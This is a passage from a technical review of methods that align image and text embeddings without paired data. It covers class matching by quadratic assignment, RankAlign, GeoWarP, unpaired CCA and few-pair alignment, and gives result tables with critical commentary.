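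The solver comparison on CIFAR-10 used DINOv2, All-Roberta-large-v1 and 20 random halves of the photos. FAQ is a fast approximate method, and the optimal transport method lets a class be matched partly to several names during the search. MPOpt is a solver from computer vision, and Gurobi is a commercial optimisation program.

| Solver | Classes matched correctly (%) | Average cost | Runs that found the minimum (%) |
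|---|---|---|---|
| Random permutation | 6.5 | 1.81 | 0 |
| Local CKA | 18.5 | 0.53 | 5 |
| Optimal transport | 33.5 | 1.31 | 0 |
| FAQ | 38.0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| MPOpt | 94.0 | 0.33 | 90 |
| Gurobi | 100 | 0.32 | 100 |
| Factorised Hahn-Grant | 100 | 0.32 | 100 |

FAQ closes most of the gap in objective value between a random permutation and the optimal matching but still gets most of the classes wrong, so a nearly optimal matching can be of little use in this problem. The original work on local CKA always used known pairs, so the method's low score without them is weak evidence of how well it works with them.

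### Ten classes

With only ten classes, we can try every permutation, so the results below don't depend on a solver. They show the percentage of classes that the permutation with the lowest objective value matched correctly. A random permutation gets one class in ten right on average. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, but with larger ImageNet photos.

| Image encoder | CIFAR-10, MPNet | CIFAR-10, All-Roberta | CINIC-10, MPNet | CINIC-10, All-Roberta |
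|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.5 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| CLIP | 20.5 | 47 | 50 | 80 |
| DeiT | 28.5 | 59 | 10 | 40 |

DINOv2, trained only on images, and All-Roberta, trained only on text, arrange these ten classes so similarly that the relations between the classes are enough to match each one to its name. The full study covered 32 image encoders and 27 text encoders, and most combinations that the paper highlights did better than chance. How an image encoder was trained mattered more than its size, and DINOv2 did best on average.

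But the other cells show that the permutation with the lowest objective value can be badly wrong. With DeiT and MPNet on CINIC-10, it matched only one of the ten classes correctly. Local CKA reached a slightly higher value, 0.30 instead of 0.27, but matched 68% of the classes correctly on average. A better solver can't help here, because the permutation that minimizes the objective is wrong.

Someone with no pairs would also not know which cell of the table they were in. Changing the text encoder from MPNet to All-Roberta raised accuracy by 21 to 31 points in every row, but seeing this required the correct answers. The final cost is no guide either, since on CINIC-10 it was 0.27 for the failed match with DeiT and 0.46 for the perfect match with DINOv2. Costs from different encoders may not be comparable, but there is little else to go by. Repeating the matching with different halves of the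 photos could give some warning. For DINOv2 and MPNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy had a standard deviation of 24 points across such halves, so the matching must have changed. However, a stable result can still be wrong, as it was for DeiT on CINIC-10, where the result was the same every time.

Schnaus and colleagues chose the Gromov-Wasserstein distance because it did best in a preliminary comparison. It scored 69.5% against CKA's 63.5% on CIFAR-10, a difference well within the variation between runs, and 79% against CKA's 80% on CINIC-10.

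### More classes, and easier ones

For larger problems, they searched CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 for subsets S in which the two tables already agree well, rather than picking classes at random. They did this by calculating the total mismatch between X(i, k) and Y(i, k) over the classes in S, which requires the true correspondence. The matching step doesn't receive that correspondence, but someone who lacked it could not choose these subsets.

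The solver ran for up to an hour on each matching, using the ten best subsets for each problem size. Many subsets of fewer than 40 classes gave accurate matchings, and accuracy fell as the subsets grew. This shows that some sets of classes can be matched accurately, but not that a given list of 30 classes would work.

The decline could come from the solver, from the classes becoming more alike, or both. Beyond 40 classes, the solver could not prove that it had found the minimum, and at 100 there was still a large gap between its lower bound and its best permutation. Schnaus and colleagues point to the similarity of the classes when they discuss DINOv2, whose accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell faster than that of CLIP and DeiT. They suggest that DINOv2 is consistent with text on broad concepts but less so on fine ones, which would fit the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues measured. Because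 the search was also failing at these sizes, we can't tell from the decline alone how much the encoders disagree.

### A classifier with no labelled images

The matching described so far relies on photos that someone has already sorted by class. As a proof of concept, Schnaus and colleagues replaced this sorting with k-means, a standard method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, each around its own centre. They divided the CIFAR-10 image embeddings into ten clusters, matched the cluster centres with the ten class names, and gave every photo the name of its cluster.

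| Image encoder | With All-Roberta (%) | With MPNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 51.1 | 37.3 |
| DeiT | 45.4 | 26.8 |
| CLIP | 28.6 | 28.8 |

The best result, 51.1% of photos classified correctly, is far above chance. For DeiT with All-Roberta, accuracy would have been 84.6% if every cluster had received its best name, so imperfect clusters account for about 15 percentage points of error and wrong names for another 39. All photos in a cluster get the same name, so a user would see some classes labelled well and others consistently labelled with the wrong word.

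Imperfect clusters also make the matching harder. DINOv2 and All-Roberta matched all ten classes when the averages came from correctly sorted photos. If a cluster of cars includes some trucks, its centre has slightly different similarities to the other centres, which is enough to cause mismatches between close classes.

### Comparing ranks instead of values

Two encoders can both place cats closer to dogs than to planes but give these similarities very different values. A matching objective based on squared differences then penalises the true matching for differences unrelated to meaning. *RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) replaces each similarity with its rank divided by the number of class pairs, which is M = N(N − 1)/2 for N classes. The lowest similarity in a table becomes 1/M, the next 2/M, and the highest 1.

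In the example with three classes, the pairs have the same order in both tables, with cat and dog first, dog and plane second, and cat and plane third. The entries in both tables therefore become 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the mismatch of the true matching falls to zero. The sum of the products is 14/9 for the true matching and 13/9 with cat and dog swapped.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if both tables rank all the pairs in the same order without ties, and there are at least three classes, the true matching always scores highest. Its guaranteed lead is 1/M², where M is the number of pairs, so it is 1/9 in the example. With 100 classes, M is 4,950 and the guaranteed lead is about 0.00000004 on a score of roughly 1,650. Real encoders will rank many of those pairs differently. A second proof covers rankings that only partly match, and bounds the number of errors by how much the rankings differ and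 how distinguishable the classes are. Measuring how much the rankings differ requires the true matching, so users can't use this bound to decide whether to trust a result.

Ranking isn't new in itself. Maximising the sum of products of ranks is the same as maximising the rank correlation between the tables, which Roads and Love used as their score in 2019. But the version in the experiments does more:

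- It passes each rank u through −log(1 − u + 1/(2M)), which stretches the top of the scale. With 100 classes, the closest pair gets a value of 9.2 and the middle pair 0.7.
- It ranks the neighbours of each class separately and gives these ranks a similar stretch.
- It standardises the two resulting tables and adds them together.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-100 classes matched correctly, as an average over five runs, with sentence encoders on the text side.

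| Image encoder | 30 classes | 50 classes | 70 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| DINOv2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| DeiT | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Zhao and colleagues used the true correspondence to choose the smaller subsets, as in the Blind Match experiments. The last column is more informative because it covers all 100 classes in CIFAR-100, so no selection was involved. Matching 68 of the 100 classes from DINOv2 with no pairs is a much stronger result than any in the 2025 paper. If it holds up, DINOv2 and a sentence encoder also share a good deal of structure among fine-grained classes, which Blind Match failed to use.

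The results are uncertain enough to justify waiting for a replication. The accuracy with DINOv2 and 100 classes had a standard deviation of 0.15, and the paper's text gives a range of roughly 30–60% for that size, which doesn't match its tables. The size of RankAlign's improvement is also unclear. For CLIP and 50 classes, RankAlign scores 0.98 in two tables, but one table lists an accuracy of 0.77 for Blind Match and the other lists 0.01 for the same kind of matching on untransformed similarities.

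The second of those tables also casts doubt on the explanation. It includes quantile normalisation, which gives the image and text tables the same distribution of values. This also makes two tables in the same order identical, so the proof should apply equally, but the method matched only 7% of 50 classes. Ranking each class's neighbours separately reached 14%. The gain therefore probably comes more from the extra weight on the closest pairs, or from combining the two kinds of rank, than from ignoring the values. Zhao and colleagues did not test the stretching on its own.

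On 12 diagnostic categories from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, Blind Match's accuracy stayed near chance, at 0.06 to 0.10. RankAlign reached 0.62 with DINOv2, though with a standard deviation of 0.30. On 20 groups of web images, RankAlign improved DINOv2's accuracy from 0.59 to 0.96 but lowered CLIP's from 0.77 to 0.68. These groups were formed by comparing the images' captions with category names, so preparing the data did involve image-text pairs.

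In another test, they moved 40% of the photos in each class to random other classes before averaging. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69% on CIFAR-100 and from 74% to 42% on ImageNet-100. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because photos from random classes pull every average towards roughly the same point, and subtracting the overall mean largely removes that shift. CSA tolerated shuffled labels for a similar reason. Clustering errors are different because they mix up classes that look alike, and Zhao and colleagues name noisy clusters as a major weakness of their method.

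### Symmetry and computing cost

Some sets of classes can't be matched by their relations, however good the encoders are. If all the classes are equally similar to each other, every permutation fits equally well. The same problem arises when two groups have the same internal similarities, as in the earlier example of three animals and three vehicles. Adding another class can break such a tie if it is closer to one group than to the other in both spaces. Whether a class can be matched therefore depends on which other classes are in the set. Roads and Love make this point about early childhood words, where "toothbrush" isn't easy to match in itself but can be easy among the right other words.

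Computing time may be less of a barrier than it seemed in 2025. RankAlign's most accurate results used the factorised Hahn-Grant solver, which reached the 300-second limit. With the optimal transport solver, it matched 69% of 100 classes in under three seconds, compared with 79% for Hahn-Grant. Both solvers start from the result of a simpler search that repeatedly improves a permutation, and on 50 classes all the solvers reached 98% accuracy. This suggests that the simpler search finds most of the correct matches once the tables are in a suitable form. Nobody has shown that it would still work with 1,000 classes, where there are almost 500,000 pairs of classes to compare.

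### What someone has to know already

All these experiments assume a complete list of class names, with exactly one name for each group of images. Even the classifier built on k-means requires the names of all ten classes. If the list includes a name with no images, or lacks a name for one of the groups, a strict one-to-one matching has to give some group a wrong name. That wrong match may also disturb other matches, since how well each match scores depends on the others.

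Except in the k-means experiment, the methods also start from images already sorted into classes. Whoever sorts photos into cats and dogs usually knows the words "cat" and "dog" and could label the classes directly. Zhao and colleagues accept that known anchors are often simpler and more practical. They suggest that matching without them could be useful when different people maintain the image groups and the list of terms, and as a test of how compatible two encoders are. The second use seems more convincing at present.

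Known labels also influenced some of the text descriptions. For ImageNet-100, Schnaus and colleagues added a dictionary definition to every class name because this improved performance. The advantage is small compared with that from choosing the encoders or subsets, but a user without labels could not have discovered it.

The phrase "no image-text pairs" can also describe a much easier task. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) pairs each class's weight vector from a trained image classifier with the text embedding of the class's name. It reports useful zero-shot accuracy from a map trained on these pairs alone. The method uses no captions, but the classifier's labels already show which vector goes with which name, so there is no permutation to find.

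Without sorted images or a list of classes, one can cluster both collections and match the cluster centres. In their 2026 work on whole collections, Schnaus and colleagues do this with 30 clusters on each side, but only to get a rough first alignment. In their tests of the design choices, the quality of the QAP solution mattered most.

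## Can whole collections of images and texts be aligned with no pairs?

Individual photos are harder to match than classes, because the details peculiar to each photo aren't averaged out, and its caption may mention none of them. To tell one kitchen photo from another, the two encoders would also have to place the same items close together. In large collections, Koepke and colleagues found the least agreement between encoders on these close neighbours.

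The number of items also rules out the class-matching methods. Half of COCO's training set contains about 41,000 items, so each table of similarities would have 1.7 billion entries. With more than 40 classes, the quadratic assignment problem (QAP) solvers already had difficulty proving that they had found the minimum.

A correct matching may not exist. In the split COCO data, for example, no photo has its own caption among the texts. The matching is therefore used only to fit a map that is meant to work on new images and texts. Matching a photo of a bus with the caption of a different bus still helps to fit a rotation, so the matching can contain many errors as long as they mostly cancel out.

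### Alternating between a matching and a map

If someone knew the map, they could carry every image into the text space and find the one-to-one matching with the smallest total squared distance. This is a linear assignment. If they knew the matching, a Procrustes fit would give them the best orthogonal map. Wasserstein Procrustes looks for both at once by minimising

Σ ‖Rxᵢ − y_π(i)‖²

over all orthogonal maps R and one-to-one matchings π. It starts from a rough map, finds the best matching for that map, refits the map to the matching, and repeats. On a fixed set of items, neither step can increase the sum, so the procedure always settles, but it can settle on a wrong answer.

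Suppose that photos of a dog, a bus and a plate of pasta lie at 0, 100 and 220 degrees on a circle of radius 1. The three corresponding words lie at the same angles in their own space, so the correct map is a rotation of 0 degrees. If the procedure starts with a rotation of 50 degrees, the best matching still pairs every photo with the correct word, and refitting the map to these pairs removes the rotation.

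If the map starts as a turn of 120 degrees, the dog photo lands at 120 degrees and gets the word "bus". The bus photo lands exactly on "pasta", and the pasta photo lands at 340 degrees and gets "dog". To land exactly on their assigned words, the dog photo would have to turn back by 20 degrees and the pasta photo forward by 20 degrees. These corrections cancel out, so the map stays the same and every photo keeps the wrong word.

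The sum of squared distances is then 0.24, when it could be 0, and this difference reveals the error. With real encoders, however, even the right map leaves a large sum, and someone without pairs doesn't know how large it should be.

The method became prominent in research on word translation. Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, used it to infer a bilingual dictionary from two sets of word embeddings, each trained on text in one language. They drew a batch of words from each set, matched the two batches, adjusted the rotation slightly, and repeated this with new batches. In four preliminary tests on word embeddings, accuracy was 39–70% with random starting points and 98.5–100% with starting points calculated from the two similarity tables. Later methods applied similar ideas to whole texts. One is mini-vec2vec, which Guy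 Dar introduced in 2025 to connect two text encoders.

### GeoWarP, step by step

The starting points used in word translation rely on the two spaces having nearly the same shape, even in fine detail. Image and text spaces are similar mostly in their coarse structure, so Schnaus and colleagues start by matching clusters, an idea they take from mini-vec2vec. Their method, GeoWarP (geometric initialisation and Wasserstein Procrustes), first subtracts the mean from each set of embeddings and scales every embedding to length 1, then follows these steps.

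1. Draw 10,000 images and 10,000 texts at random.
2. Divide each sample into 30 clusters with k-means and keep the 30 centres.
3. Find the one-to-one matching of image centres and text centres with the highest CKA. This is a QAP with 30 items.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are 30 matched sets of centres, which makes 900 matched pairs (a, b). Average the products abᵀ over these pairs to get a matrix M.
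5. Score every image x against every text y in a block of up to 10,000 of each by xᵀMy, and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total score. Do this for each block. The results are pseudo-pairs, which the method treats as if they were real pairs.
6. Fit an orthogonal map to the pseudo-pairs with Procrustes.
7. Draw a new 10,000 images and 10,000 texts, map the images into the text space, and match the two samples by linear assignment.
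8. Refit the orthogonal map to these matches. Repeat steps 7 and 8 until there have been 100 rounds.

The score in step 5 is the average of (x·a)(b·y) over the 900 pairs of centres. Untruncated ASIF scores an image and a text the same way, but its anchors are captioned photographs. The anchors in step 5 are cluster centres, paired according to the algorithm's estimate of which ones belong together.

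The repetition in step 4 matters because a single clustering can produce a poor matching. With DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B on COCO, the FOSCTTM before refinement was 0.148 with one clustering and 0.076 with 30. The standard deviation between runs also fell, from 0.088 to 0.023. Stability matters more without pairs because there is no way to tell which run is best, so Schnaus and colleagues report averages over runs rather than the best one.

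### Results on COCO

The main test covered all 21 combinations of seven image encoders and three text encoders. The image encoders were versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, iBOT and Franca, all trained without captions. The text encoders were MPNet, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Qwen3-8B, a language model that the team prompted to imagine what the scene in a caption would look like. Qwen3-8B generated up to 128 tokens, and the average of its internal states over these tokens served as the caption's embedding.

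COCO has about five captions per image. The team averaged the embeddings of each image's captions, so each text in this test depends less on one person's wording than a single caption would. The table gives the average error on the 40,504 held-out pairs. The last row shows a single model trained on image-text pairs.

| Method | FOSCTTM | Wrong texts ahead of the right one |
|---|---|---|
| mini-vec2vec | 0.223 | about 9,000 |
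| GeoWarP | 0.154 | about 6,200 |
| CLIP (large model) | 0.0006 | about 24 |

GeoWarP did better than mini-vec2vec on 17 of the 21 combinations. Another method for text encoders, vec2vec, generally performed close to chance. It trains a map against a second network, which is trained to distinguish mapped embeddings from real ones, and this kind of training is often unstable.

A random map would place about 20,000 wrong texts ahead of the right one, so GeoWarP recovers some alignment without pairs, but 6,200 wrong texts is still far too many for caption search. Schnaus and colleagues describe the alignment as coarse: it usually matches the type of scene and the broad category of object, which also puts zero-shot classification well above chance.

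Results also vary widely between encoder combinations. In the team's tests of the design, DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.020, or about 800 wrong texts, so other combinations must have done much worse than the average of 0.154. That average is about three times the cutoff of 0.05 that Yin and colleagues use for a failed alignment. Their own method, which pools several encoders, stays well below that cutoff.

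### How much depends on the starting point?

Schnaus and colleagues compared several ways to find the first matching. After each one, they applied the same Procrustes fit but no refinement. They tested one image-text combination, DINOv2 with Qwen3-8B, and one combination of two text encoders. The table gives the FOSCTTM.

| Starting point | Image and text encoder | Two text encoders |
|---|---|---|
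| Match the main directions of variation | 0.265 | 0.503 |
| Match items by their sorted similarities | 0.472 | 0.499 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein on 1,024 items, random start | 0.432 | 0.455 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein on 1,024 items, uniform start | 0.316 | 0.527 |
| Cluster matching from mini-vec2vec, 30 clusters | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| Cluster matching from GeoWarP | 0.076 | 0.000 |

The first four methods scored at or near chance on the two text encoders. Later rows show that these two spaces can be aligned almost perfectly, so the methods failed because their search didn't find a good alignment. Cluster matching makes the search much easier because it matches only 30 items and ignores most of the detail on which the encoders disagree.

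GeoWarP and mini-vec2vec differ here mainly in the QAP solver. Mini-vec2vec improves a matching by swapping two items at a time, while GeoWarP uses MPOpt with an added local search. GeoWarP's solver found the proven minimum for up to 40 classes on the class-matching problems from the team's 2025 work. Schnaus and colleagues conclude that the quality of the QAP solution matters most. The results for the text encoders support this convincingly, but the difference between 0.092 and 0.076 on COCO is no larger than the variation between runs.

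Refinement made a larger difference on COCO. The 100 rounds of Wasserstein Procrustes lowered the error from 0.076 to 0.020 (standard deviation 0.015), compared with 0.046 (standard deviation 0.039) for mini-vec2vec's more complicated refinement. The advantage over mini-vec2vec is uncertain given these deviations, but the improvement over no refinement is clear. All these figures come from one image-text combination, and a combination with less shared structure might depend more on the solver.

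### Different images, different texts

The average FOSCTTM rose from 0.154 to 0.236 when the team fitted the map with images from COCO and texts from Stanford Paragraph Captions, still scoring it on the held-out COCO pairs.

Most of the increase came from Qwen3-8B, whose imagined scenes work well with short captions but badly with detailed ones. If its seven combinations scored 0.5, the other fourteen averaged about 0.10. So for the two ordinary text-embedding models, taking the images and texts from different datasets seems to matter little.

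Using detailed descriptions for both sides was less successful. For Wasserstein Procrustes with individual pairs of encoders, Yin and colleagues report a FOSCTTM of 0.23 on Stanford Paragraph Captions, 0.36 on DCI and 0.35 on DOCCI, all of which have detailed descriptions. These collections have between 7,805 and 19,561 images, compared with COCO's 82,783, so the weaker results could be due to having less data for the clusters, the different style of text, or both.

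### Generating pictures from captions

Schnaus and colleagues also used the alignment to generate pictures from text. They trained an image generator on ImageNet photographs, with DINOv2 embeddings as its input. To turn a caption into a picture, they embedded the caption with a text encoder, mapped the embedding into DINOv2's space, and gave the result to the generator. Because the generator was trained without captions, any connection between the caption and the picture had to come from the map.

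TIFA scored the pictures on 380 prompts by generating questions from each caption and checking whether a separate vision model could answer them from the picture. Pictures generated with MPNet and no pairs scored 0.552, compared with 0.267 for an arbitrary map and 0.840 for real photographs. The pictures generally showed the right kind of scene and object but often lacked the details.

MPNet's training data included COCO captions, though not the images, so it had probably already seen the texts used for the alignment. The team repeated the test with Contriever, a text encoder trained on web text without COCO. The score fell to 0.419, still well above the 0.247 of an arbitrary map. The alignment therefore doesn't depend on earlier exposure to COCO's captions, though that exposure may have helped MPNet.

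### CKA and success in other fields

Nothing in GeoWarP is specific to images and texts. Schnaus and colleagues also applied it to data from biology, chemistry, astronomy and other fields, where pairs are often scarce. The table gives some of the results.

| The two kinds of data | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|
| Texts in two text encoders | 0.000 |
| Brain scans of two people | 0.033 |
| Gene expression and chromatin accessibility in blood cells | 0.089 |
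| Tissue images and gene expression | 0.369 |
| Mass spectra and molecules | 0.475 |
| Galaxy images and galaxy spectra | 0.574 |

Across all 14 kinds of pairing, CKA explained 69% of the variance in FOSCTTM. The five best-aligned pairings all had a CKA above 0.6, while the six near chance had a CKA of 0.25 or less. For images and texts, CKA explained 73% of the variance, while neighbour overlap explained only 40%.

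Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that the trend towards greater agreement mostly disappeared from CKA after their correction but survived in neighbour overlap. Yet CKA is a better guide than neighbour overlap to whether an orthogonal map will work, probably because such a map preserves distances and CKA takes them into account. The two findings are compatible because the first is about a trend across models and the second is about differences between particular combinations. Schnaus and colleagues also used a version of CKA that corrects for some of the bias from small samples.

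The correlation isn't entirely independent evidence, because GeoWarP chooses its cluster matching by maximising CKA. A different kind of aligner might depend less on CKA. High CKA doesn't guarantee accurate alignment either. Measurements of RNA and surface proteins in the same cells had a CKA of 0.96 but a FOSCTTM of 0.225, and the error varied widely between runs. Calculating CKA in advance also requires known pairs.

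### Unpaired CCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds directions that two spaces share, but it needs pairs. Ben-Ari, Talmon and Shaham (2026), in *Unpaired Canonical Correlation Analysis*, try to find these directions without pairs. Their method, UCCA, first whitens each space, so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. For a matching π, let

C_π = Σ xᵢ y_π(i)ᵀ,

with singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …. After suitable scaling, these are the correlations that CCA would find if π were the true matching. A natural approach is therefore to look for the matching with the largest sum Σ sₖ, which is called the nuclear norm of C_π.

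The derivation of the Procrustes fit showed that the best rotation for a given matching achieves exactly this sum. Apart from the whitening, UCCA's ideal objective is thus the same as that of Wasserstein Procrustes, and it is just as hard to optimise. Adding up the squares of the singular values instead gives the squared Frobenius norm, which has a simpler form:

Σ sₖ² = Σ (xᵢ·xⱼ)(y_π(i)·y_π(j)),

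where the second sum runs over all i and j. The right-hand side contains only similarities within each space, so the unknown rotation has disappeared. Maximising it is a QAP, as the paper's first theorem states. Grave and colleagues had made the same substitution in 2018 to find a starting point, but they didn't claim that both objectives lead to the same matching. GeoWarP uses both as well. Its cluster matching maximises the sum of squares for the centres, and its refinement works on the plain sum.

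### When do the two objectives agree?

Suppose one matching has singular values of 0.6 and 0.6, and another has 0.9 and 0.2. The first has the larger sum (1.2 compared with 1.1), but the second has the larger sum of squares (0.85 compared with 0.72), because squaring gives more weight to one strong correlation than to two moderate ones. The QAP would therefore return the second matching, although CCA needs the first.

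The paper's second theorem rules this out with an assumption called weak majorisation. The matching with the largest total must also have the largest s₁, the largest s₁ + s₂, and so on for every partial sum. The example violates this assumption at s₁, since 0.6 is less than 0.9. When the assumption holds, both objectives have the same solution.

Ben-Ari and colleagues call the assumption mild. They prove that it holds if one space is an exact rotation of the other, and that in a large enough collection it almost certainly holds when the best matching is compared with a random one. But the theorem applies only if the assumption holds against every other matching. It is most likely to fail against wrong matchings that score nearly as well as the best, and a random draw would hardly ever produce one. The paper's tests on real data also compare the true matching with random shuffles, so they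 are unlikely to cover these cases either.

In another check, the team took the QAP's matching, fitted the best rotation to it, and matched the items again. The matching rarely changed, so alternating between the two steps would usually stop there, but the dog, bus and pasta example shows that it can also stop at a wrong answer.

Their most direct evidence comes from a synthetic set of ten points, where they tried all 3.6 million matchings. Matchings with a higher QAP score tended to give a higher true correlation, and the best matching by one measure was almost the best by the other. This is encouraging, but the test used two artificial curves with nearly the same shape.

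### How well UCCA recovers correlations

The algorithm resembles the first half of GeoWarP. It reduces each space to its ten main directions, whitens them, and finds 20 cluster centres in each space. It then matches the centres with a swapping search restarted 50 times. After 500 repetitions, it applies ordinary CCA to the resulting 10,000 matched pairs of centres. It does not refine the alignment further using individual images and texts.

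Ben-Ari and colleagues tested UCCA with a small DINOv2 model and a small sentence encoder, MiniLM. They fit the map using only 872 images and 872 texts not paired with them for COCO, and 2,744 of each for Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs. They then measured the correlation between true pairs in each of the first two components and added the two values, so the maximum is 2.

| Method | Flickr8k | COCO |
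|---|---|---|
| Shared component analysis (SCA) | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Unsupervised correlation analysis (UCA) | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| UCCA | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| CCA with true pairs | 1.57 | 1.77 |

UCCA recovers a large part of the correlation from very little data, while the earlier methods find almost none. The comparison somewhat favours UCCA, because the other methods were run on images and texts with settings tuned on handwritten digits. The differences are probably too large for this to explain.

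The search again worked because of the QAP. When the team alternated directly between matching and CCA, with the same number of restarts, the result on COCO was 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.36. Random starting points also did badly in GeoWarP's experiments.

The clustering method also mattered on Flickr8k. Replacing k-means with a Gaussian mixture model, which also accounts for each cluster's shape, raised the total correlation from 0.72 to 1.37. Ben-Ari and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable, which is fair only for the other datasets. A user without pairs wouldn't know that the Gaussian mixture model was better on Flickr8k.

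### Would a high correlation mean successful retrieval?

A high total correlation is compatible with poor caption retrieval. On COCO, UCCA's first two components had an average correlation of about 0.69. Suppose that each component has a correlation of ρ between an image and its caption, and that the values are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The best prediction from the image misses the right caption with a variance of 1 − ρ² per component. It misses a random caption with a variance of 1 + ρ². With two components, the chance that the random caption is closer is

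(1 − ρ²) / [(1 − ρ²) + (1 + ρ²)] = (1 − ρ²)/2.

This is the expected FOSCTTM. For ρ = 0.69 it is about 0.26, so about a quarter of all captions would rank ahead of the right one. Even CCA fitted on true pairs, which reached an average correlation of 0.88 on COCO, would score about 0.11. Yin and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.05, so both would count as failures.

UCCA's correlation results could therefore be correct even if it failed a retrieval test with every combination of encoders. Two components can be enough to tell a photo of food from one of a street, but not much more. More components would help if they also correlated well, but UCCA keeps only ten directions of each space, whereas GeoWarP uses the full embeddings.

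The paper's own classification test on COCO doesn't settle the matter either, because it is a poor way to compare alignments. In one direction, a competing method called SCOTv2 classified 30% of items correctly, compared with 23% for CCA with true pairs, even though SCOTv2's total correlation was practically zero.

### What can theory guarantee?

Identifiability theory studies whether the data determine the right answer, regardless of how good the search is. In the simplest case, the text embeddings are an exact rotated copy of the image embeddings in an unknown order. The true matching then fits perfectly, and another matching can fit as well only if the set of points is symmetric, like the earlier example of three animals and three vehicles. Thousands of points in hundreds of dimensions are very unlikely to have an exact symmetry, so the data determine the map in this case.

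Real unpaired collections contain different items, so no matching fits exactly and one can compare only the overall distributions. Any rotation that leaves a distribution unchanged therefore cannot be detected. If the embeddings were normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, this would apply to all rotations, and no amount of unpaired data could reveal the right one. If the spread differed between directions, one could match the directions by their spread but still not tell which way each should point, so ten directions would leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good maps.

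Whitening makes the spread equal in every direction, so UCCA depends only on other features of the distribution, such as clusters and the gaps between them. GeoWarP can also use differences in spread, but it too looks for clusters first. Their success on COCO suggests that embeddings of everyday scenes are uneven enough to determine at least a coarse map.

Two papers from 2024 study such questions formally. *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*, by Even, Ganassali and colleagues, investigates how much information the Wasserstein Procrustes problem contains. *Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures*, by Timilsina, Shrestha and Fu, introduces SCA, a method in the table above meant to identify the components that two unpaired kinds of data share. Ben-Ari and colleagues note that SCA's theory doesn't cover correlation, which may be one reason it scored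 near zero in their tests.

Any guarantee of this kind depends on assumptions about how the two sets of embeddings are related, and no theorem can show that a particular image encoder and text encoder meet them. The most basic assumption, that the best-scoring matching is the true one, was false in the failed class matching with DeiT and MPNet on CINIC-10.

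## How few pairs are enough?

An orthogonal map between two 768-dimensional spaces has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free parameters. One exact pair fixes 767 of them by determining where the map sends one direction. A second pair fixes another 766, because the map preserves the angle between the two directions, and each further independent pair fixes one fewer than the last. A hundred such pairs fix 71,750 parameters, about a quarter of the total. They determine the map on the 100-dimensional subspace that the paired images span, but any rotation of the other 668 dimensions fits the pairs equally well. By this count, determining the whole map takes about as many pairs as the embeddings have dimensions.

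Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so this estimate is too pessimistic. If embeddings pointed equally often in all directions, the 100-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, only 100/768 of a new embedding's squared length, or 13%. But if 50 directions account for 80% of the variation, a hundred random pairs can cover those 50, and most of the undetermined parameters concern directions in which photographs hardly differ. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between image and text encoders, so making a map accurate in the other dimensions improves it little.

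A map can also rank captions well even when the pairs leave most of it undetermined. Suppose embeddings point in random directions and the two spaces differ by an exact rotation. With 100 pairs, a mapped image has an average cosine of 0.13 with its own caption and 0 with a wrong one. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a wrong caption scores higher than the right one only about 0.6% of the time, which is a FOSCTTM of 0.006.

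Real pairs carry less information than these ideal ones. Captions are incomplete and the encoders don't differ by an exact rotation, so even the best map fits each pair only approximately, and averaging out the errors takes extra pairs. Real collections also contain many captions of similar scenes, whose embeddings are harder to tell apart than random directions. Methods for small numbers of pairs compensate by restricting the map, using unpaired images and texts, or both.

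### Keeping the original neighbourhoods

Gröger and colleagues train one function for image embeddings and one for text embeddings, usually with CLIP's training objective. With few pairs, a function can meet this objective on the training data and still distort how other embeddings relate to each other, for example by moving embeddings of wolf photos away from those of dog photos. STRUCTURE is an extra term in the objective that penalises such changes.

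1. Scale the embeddings to length 1 and subtract their mean, both before and after the function is applied.
2. Compute the table of similarities S between the training images in each of the two versions.
3. Turn each row into probabilities, P(i, j) = exp(S(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(S(i, k)/τ), where a small τ gives more weight to close neighbours.
4. Measure how much the two tables of probabilities differ, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 only if they are identical.

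A second penalty is computed the same way for texts. The training objective is the original one plus λ times the sum of the two penalties, where λ sets their strength.

Suppose a dog photo has a similarity of 0.8 with a wolf photo and 0.2 with a bus photo, and τ is 0.2. The wolf's probability is about 20 (e³) times the bus's. If the function makes both similarities 0.5, the two probabilities become equal and the penalty rises. A rotation leaves all the similarities unchanged, so it adds no penalty. STRUCTURE therefore discourages the same distortions that an orthogonal map rules out, but the function can still stretch the space if this improves the pairs' alignment enough to outweigh the penalty.

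Gröger and colleagues also chose which layers to align, using the two with the highest neighbour overlap, measured on about 5,000 pairs, instead of the last layer of each encoder. The table shows results for a vision transformer and the text encoder RoBERTa with 80,000 COCO pairs. The first three columns give zero-shot accuracy and the last two give retrieval at rank 1 on Flickr30k, all in percent.

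| Method | STL-10 | ImageNet | Pets | Caption for an image | Image for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map, last layers | 75.6 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 32.5 | 22.1 |
| Linear map, most similar layers | 79.7 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 35.3 | 24.0 |
| The same with STRUCTURE | 92.6 | 24.7 | 13.2 | 65.8 | 53.7 |
| CSA, last layers | 77.9 | 23.2 | 14.4 | 47.0 | 38.3 |
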